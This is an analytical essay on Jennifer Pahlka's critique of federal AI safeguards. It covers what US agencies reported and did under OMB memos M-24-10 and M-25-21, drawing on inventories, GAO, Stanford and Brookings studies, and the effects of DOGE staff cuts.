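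Officials can also abuse discretion. The hiring rules that Pahlka finds stifling grew out of nineteenth-century laws against patronage. In *The Live, Dangerous, Lopsided Experiment of AI in Government*, Brown (2026) argues that AI is making the government less transparent and accountable under leaders opposed to democracy. Sill (2026), from the libertarian Reason Foundation, calls for clear rules, human oversight and enforceable accountability in *Government agencies must be held responsible for negative outcomes*.

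Pahlka wants civil servants to be independent enough to give unwelcome scientific advice without losing their jobs. That would protect officials from politicians, but it wouldn't help a citizen whom an official treats unfairly. She relies on holding agencies accountable for outcomes instead of procedure to protect citizens. The economist Tyler Cowen told her in the 2025 interview that outcomes are so hard to measure that agencies would end up being held accountable for procedure again. She conceded much of this and proposed revising targets more often.

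In *State Capacity for the AI Era*, a 2026 ChinaTalk interview, Pahlka herself raises a deeper difficulty, which is that legislators often write detailed procedures because they can agree on those but not on a program's goal. Agencies then have no agreed outcome to answer for. The economist James Broughel, who also worries about incentives, argues in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* (2026) that more capable agencies may only produce better-looking justifications for the same decisions.

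In *Disrupting the Disruption Narrative*, Alondra Nelson (2025), a professor at the Institute for Advanced Study, argues that safeguards support innovation: "Guardrails are essential enablers, not obstacles." She wants governments to apply existing law to AI, write new law where needed and revise policy as they learn. Her model for revision is the National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary risk framework, which has numbered versions, as software does.

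Nelson writes mostly about companies that evade regulation and doesn't mention Pahlka. Both favor frequent revision, but Nelson fears that powerful firms will escape the rules, while Pahlka fears that timid officials will obey them too literally. Both can happen in the same agency if a vendor resists scrutiny while the staff fill in forms. Pahlka has not answered Nelson's argument in the essay, the testimony or these interviews.

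### Her position in 2025 and 2026

Pahlka's basic argument has not changed, but she has become more hopeful that AI can help undo rigidity. In a 2026 interview with UX Magazine, she calls herself "super bullish" on using it to trace supposed requirements to their source. Her example is the belief that the law obliges the IRS to keep its fax machines. She suspects that someone decades ago took a demand for secure transmission to mean faxes, though she hasn't found the document.

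Her Recoding America Fund, which raises money for government reform, is helping two unnamed states look for needless rules, such as demands for handwritten signatures. She says she still believes in safeguards, but in "the right number and size". She thinks reformers must admit that safeguards that are each worthwhile can together stop a program from working, and then choose which ones to keep.

Despite her taste for disruption, Pahlka had reservations about DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting drive. In March 2025, she accepted that reform would require more tolerance of mistakes but thought some of the cuts were in the wrong places. By 2026, she had concluded that the government had cut staff without reducing the amount of work. The remaining staff still had to follow the old procedures.

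Pahlka now treats AI guidance as one of many obstacles. She told ChinaTalk that procurement, contracting and legal review also hold agencies back, and that everything depends on whether the civil service is fit for its job. She worries that governments will lock in restrictions before they understand what AI can do, and cites a New York law that, as she describes it, forbids changing a public servant's job because of AI. She also criticizes the Biden-era safeguards more strongly than before. In 2024 she wrote that they were "likely" to function as barricades, and in 2026 she said that such guardrails become barriers "you simply cannot overcome". She still did not name an AI project that the safeguards had stopped.

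## What happened in agencies under the memo and after it was replaced?

The federal inventories and the main outside assessments from 2024 to 2026 record how many AI uses agencies reported, how many fell under the strict practices, and what agencies did at each deadline. None of them clearly identifies a low-risk AI project that the Biden safeguards stopped, but if an official talked a team out of an idea before work began, the project would not appear in them.

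### The December 2024 deadline

By December 16, 2024, two weeks after the deadline for adopting the minimum practices, agencies had reported more than 1,700 AI uses, according to the federal CIO Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference*. They had classed 227 of these as rights-impacting or safety-impacting, and OMB had granted extensions for 206 of them. Agencies most often wanted more time for independent evaluations, for mitigating emerging risks and for impact assessments. When deciding on extensions, OMB considered whether switching off the AI would interrupt a critical government service.

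FedScoop's *Federal government discloses more than 1,700 AI use cases* (2024) reported that 145 of the 227 were at the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals, so the government-wide figures largely describe one department. Late submissions then raised the totals, but the extension figure comes from the earlier count. OMB's *2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory* lists 2,133 uses as of January 23, 2025, with 351 flagged.

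These numbers go against part of the forecast. The Stanford RegLab signatories had feared a definition that would cover most government AI, but under the narrower final wording, agencies flagged about one use in six. OMB was also flexible, granting extensions freely. But agencies needed extensions for nine in ten of their flagged uses, so eight months was too short for the work.

Agencies had already done much of that work. Clare Martorana, then the federal chief information officer, reported in *AI in Action* (2025) that they had completed impact assessments for more than 80% of flagged uses and independent evaluations for more than 70%. Many of the systems with extensions must therefore have lacked only some of the practices. She also wrote that OMB had granted extensions "in select cases", which doesn't fit the figure of 206 out of 227. Neither she nor the CIO Council gave a total for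 waivers or for systems that agencies shut down.

The extensions could have run until December 2025, but OMB rescinded the memo that April. Most of the flagged systems never faced a forced shutdown under Biden's rules, and nobody can know which ones agencies would have switched off.

### What agencies said was in the way

The most systematic study of the memo's first months is *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun et al., 2025), a Stanford paper co-written by Pahlka's co-signer Daniel Ho. It used public records up to October 2024 and found that 30 of the 35 largest agencies had published a compliance plan or a statement that they did not use AI. Of the 42 agencies that filed plans, 28 named barriers to using AI responsibly, most commonly a lack of resources, skilled staff and technical infrastructure.

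That list fits Pahlka's emphasis on capacity, and it contains no complaint about the safeguards. But agencies wrote these plans for OMB and had little reason to tell OMB that its own rules were the problem.

The Chief AI Officers had few resources. Wang and colleagues found that 89% of those publicly identified already held another senior job, such as chief information officer, and that only one agency had hired from outside government. About two-thirds of agencies requested no specific money for AI in their 2025 budgets. Those that did asked for an average of $270,000 to run the officer's operations, excluding the Defense Department's $435 million. The 2023 letter had warned against giving people the title without the means to do the job. An overstretched officer could easily become the extra approval step Pahlka described, but the Stanford team examined appointments, plans and budgets,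 which don't show how long projects waited for approval.

For *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), GAO asked 12 agencies what made generative AI hard to adopt. Officials at ten said existing federal policy, such as data privacy policy, could be an obstacle. They also mentioned technical resources and budgets. GAO had picked agencies that already reported generative AI uses, so its sample leaves out any agency that was too nervous to start. At the 11 agencies with AI inventories, reported uses of generative AI rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024, while Biden's order was in force. More than half of the 282 were still at the planning, purchasing or development stage.

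Interviewees and public commenters have since named particular rules that slow agencies down. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) draws on 11 interviews with current and former employees of eight agencies, along with job listings, inventories and comments sent to the White House. It lists security approvals for cloud services and for new systems, procurement regulations, and clearance under the Paperwork Reduction Act, which can take six to nine months when an agency wants to survey users. All of these are older than the AI memo, so they support Pahlka's complaint about decades of accumulated mandates much better than they support her specific worry about AI safeguards.

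Revoking Biden's order also left many AI requirements in place. In July 2025, GAO counted 94 current government-wide AI requirements in laws, executive orders and OMB guidance, according to *Federal Efforts Guided by Requirements and Advisory Groups* (2025).

### Mandates that agencies ignored

The strongest evidence against a general cascade of rigidity predates the Biden order. In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (2023), Lawrence, Cui and Ho reviewed two Trump executive orders and a 2020 law on AI line by line. In late 2022 they could verify that the government had carried out fewer than 40 percent of the 45 requirements. Because they relied on public documents, they could not tell whether it had carried out 26 of them.

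Some of the failures were clear. The researchers judged that 41 agencies probably had to publish plans on regulating AI, but only five had done so. One of the five, the Department of Energy, had written "None" in every section. Customs and Border Protection had a public website about its face-recognition system for travelers, but its parent department's AI inventory omitted the system. If officials routinely apply guidance more rigidly as it passes down through agencies, they should have met requirements this explicit.

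Pahlka's theory can still hold in a narrower form. Posting a plan requires no one's sign-off, and an agency that fails to post one delays no projects. But when a team must satisfy a safeguard before launch, an approver can insist on every step. The same agency could therefore neglect its reporting duties and still be rigid about approvals. In that case, though, the cascade would apply only to rules that a project must satisfy before it can proceed, and would no longer be the predominant dynamic in government.

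Like Pahlka, Lawrence and colleagues blame weak capacity, meaning too little expertise, leadership and staff. They also blame vague mandates and, unlike her, want the White House to specify more exactly which agencies and which AI a rule covers. They don't rule out other explanations, such as agencies discounting an order from a president about to leave office.

The later Stanford study suggests that compliance depended on more than agencies' capacity. Under the earlier order, 12% of agencies published the required plans, compared with 86% of large agencies under Biden's memo. The two groups of agencies differ somewhat, but the government is unlikely to have gained enough expertise in two years to explain the increase. Wang and colleagues attribute much of it to attention from the White House and senior officials.

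### What the Trump administration kept

In January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's order and told OMB to revise its memo, M-24-10. The memo stayed in force until April 3, 2025, when OMB director Russell Vought replaced it with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025).

The replacement memo kept much of the original's structure. Agencies still had to name a Chief AI Officer, publish inventories and compliance plans, and either follow minimum practices for the riskiest AI or stop using it. Waivers worked in nearly the same way. The main changes were to which AI was covered and how an agency could exempt it.

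| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Covered AI | "Rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" | One category, "high-impact" |
| Minimum practices | Nine for both kinds, six more for rights-impacting AI | Seven |
| Purposes presumed to qualify | 28 | 15 |
| Role AI must play for the presumption | Controls or significantly influences the outcome | Serves as "a principal basis" for it |
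| Who can rule out a presumed use | The Chief AI Officer, who must report it to OMB | An appropriate official, who must notify the Chief AI Officer in writing |
| Opting out in favor of a human | Where practicable, for rights-impacting AI | Only in pilots, when possible |

The seven practices are testing before launch, an impact assessment, monitoring, operator training, human oversight, access to human review or appeal, and a way for users and the public to give feedback. Independent review remains as part of the impact assessment. OMB dropped the separate duties to mitigate discrimination, consult affected communities and notify people of adverse decisions. IAPP's *OMB memos outline government's new AI use, procurement standards* notes that the emphasis on algorithmic bias is gone, though agencies must still describe in the impact assessment how they would mitigate unlawful discrimination.

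Some of the changes answer objections that Pahlka and her co-signers had raised. Agencies could more easily exempt a harmless tool on the presumed list. They must also weigh the expected benefit against their existing process, which is close to the comparison the signatories had wanted for disparities. Vought told agencies to let trained officials accept risks at "the lowest appropriate level", so that fewer people would hold a veto. He also exempted small, temporary pilots that the Chief AI Officer certifies, provided they follow the practices where practicable. An accompanying fact sheet, quoted by the government technology publication MeriTalk, recast Chief AI Officers as "change agents and AI advocates".

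Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar, wrote in *New White House AI Policies Introduce Government by AI* (2025) that the safeguards would probably depend on how often agencies got waivers. But agencies had easier ways to avoid the practices than getting waivers.

### The April 2026 deadline

Agencies had a year to document the seven practices. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes their progress after the April 3, 2026 deadline. The Department of Labor reported that it had paused or discontinued every use that did not meet the requirements, but it did not name any. Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for 90 high-impact systems in operation and moved four others back to an earlier stage or retired them. The State Department had no information on appeals for its two remaining high-impact uses. Five departments, including Justice and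 Homeland Security, had posted no update.

A few entries look like the overcaution Pahlka predicted. Oak Ridge National Laboratory had listed two of Microsoft's Copilot products, including its general office assistant, as high-impact AI. The Environmental Protection Agency had done the same with a records management system. Los Alamos National Laboratory filled in the high-impact practices for a document search tool that was not high-impact, and the Energy Department's Chief AI Officer waived the independent review, one of the very few waivers FedScoop found. But none of these labels is known to have stopped a tool, and the Energy Department and the EPA removed their labels around the deadline with no apparent difficulty.

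The scarcity of waivers matches the Stanford RegLab letter's prediction that officials would avoid them, but fear of scrutiny may not be the reason. An official who decides that a system is not high-impact does not need a waiver, and agencies decided this for 110 uses on the presumed list, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Many of them argued that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden policies, told FedScoop that this test could confuse some officials and give others a loophole.

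Brookings matched more than 1,000 AI uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those that agencies had flagged under Biden, 85% kept an equivalent label. Agencies downgraded 32, including nine Justice Department uses for law enforcement, such as software that helps sort threats reported to the FBI. Two Justice Department offices gave opposite classifications to what appears to be the same tool for predicting reoffending. Immigration and Customs Enforcement did not apply the high-impact label to systems that were not the "principal basis" for a decision, while Customs and Border Protection kept the label on systems that were not the sole basis.

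This differs from the pattern Pahlka described. Some offices read the same sentence of guidance more strictly and others more loosely, and some of the looser readings were in law enforcement, where a mistake can deprive someone of their liberty. Her theory explains why a nervous official reads a rule too broadly, but it explains less about why an agency that wants to use a tool reads the rule narrowly.

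Brookings also found that more than 85% of high-impact systems in operation lacked some required information about safeguards. It counted safeguards marked "in process" as missing, and several agencies revised their entries that same month, so the share may have changed. An agency may also have tested a system without reporting it. Even so, agencies had the most reason to keep complete records on these systems, and they had been working on similar practices since March 2024.

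### Looser rules and fewer technologists

The period since January 2025 is a rough test of Pahlka's view that capacity matters more than rules, because the Trump administration relaxed the AI safeguards while the government was losing technologists.

Agencies lost many AI staff, though nobody has a full count. The Biden administration's AI and Tech Talent Task Force had expected about 250 AI-related hires by the summer of 2024 and another 500 by September 2025. Brookings' *How DOGE's modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* (2026) explains that many of the people hired were still on probation when mass layoffs began in February 2025, which made them easy to dismiss. The federal workforce shrank by roughly 250,000. The government abolished the technology unit 18F and made the US Digital Service the home of DOGE. From the start of 2025 to March 2026, agencies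 advertised 160 full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise, compared with 318 technical listings that mentioned AI skills in 2024 alone.

Reported AI use grew anyway. The 2025 inventory lists 3,611 uses, 69% more than the final 2024 total, and classes 445 of them as high-impact. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts the growth at 105% because it starts from the incomplete December figure. NASA's count rose from 18 to 425, which the agency told FedScoop was mainly due to a change in what it reported. The other agencies together added more than 1,000 uses. An OMB official said that over three-quarters of the large agencies had given at least 10,000 employees a major chatbot.

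That adoption sped up as the experts left is only weak evidence against Pahlka, because buying a chatbot takes much less in-house skill than rebuilding a benefits system, and a count of uses does not measure whether any service improved. Nearly 60% of the uses whose stage is known were pilots or had not yet launched. Contractors helped develop 72% of the systems in operation whose developers are known, which is the dependence on vendors that worried her.

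The Brookings commentary suggests that DOGE made officials more cautious by tying AI to job cuts, which gave people who might have welcomed a tool a reason to stall it. This interpretation is plausible, but the commentary presents it tentatively. In the later Brookings interviews, technologists said that White House directives under both Biden and Trump had given them cover to experiment. Pahlka's account of the cascade leaves out this evidence that an order from the top can protect people who take risks as well as those who refuse them.

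Too much changed at once to credit or blame either the rules or the staffing. The White House was pressing agencies to adopt AI, the General Services Administration was negotiating government-wide prices, and the models had improved. No group of agencies kept the old rules or the old staff for comparison. The inventories are self-reported and leave out the Pentagon and whatever DOGE deployed. The administration also added controls as well as removing them. It required the language models agencies buy to be ideologically neutral, and after a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, it ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's software. Anthropic's Claude appeared 25 times in the 2025 inventory, so this one political decision threatened more identifiable AI uses than the minimum practices are known to have ended.

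Comparing agencies within a single year avoids some of these problems because they all worked under the same memo. In 2025, large agencies reported an average of 211 AI uses each, midsize agencies 48, and small agencies five. Brookings thinks uneven capacity may explain part of the gap, but larger agencies also have more programs in which to use AI, and the averages do not adjust for that.
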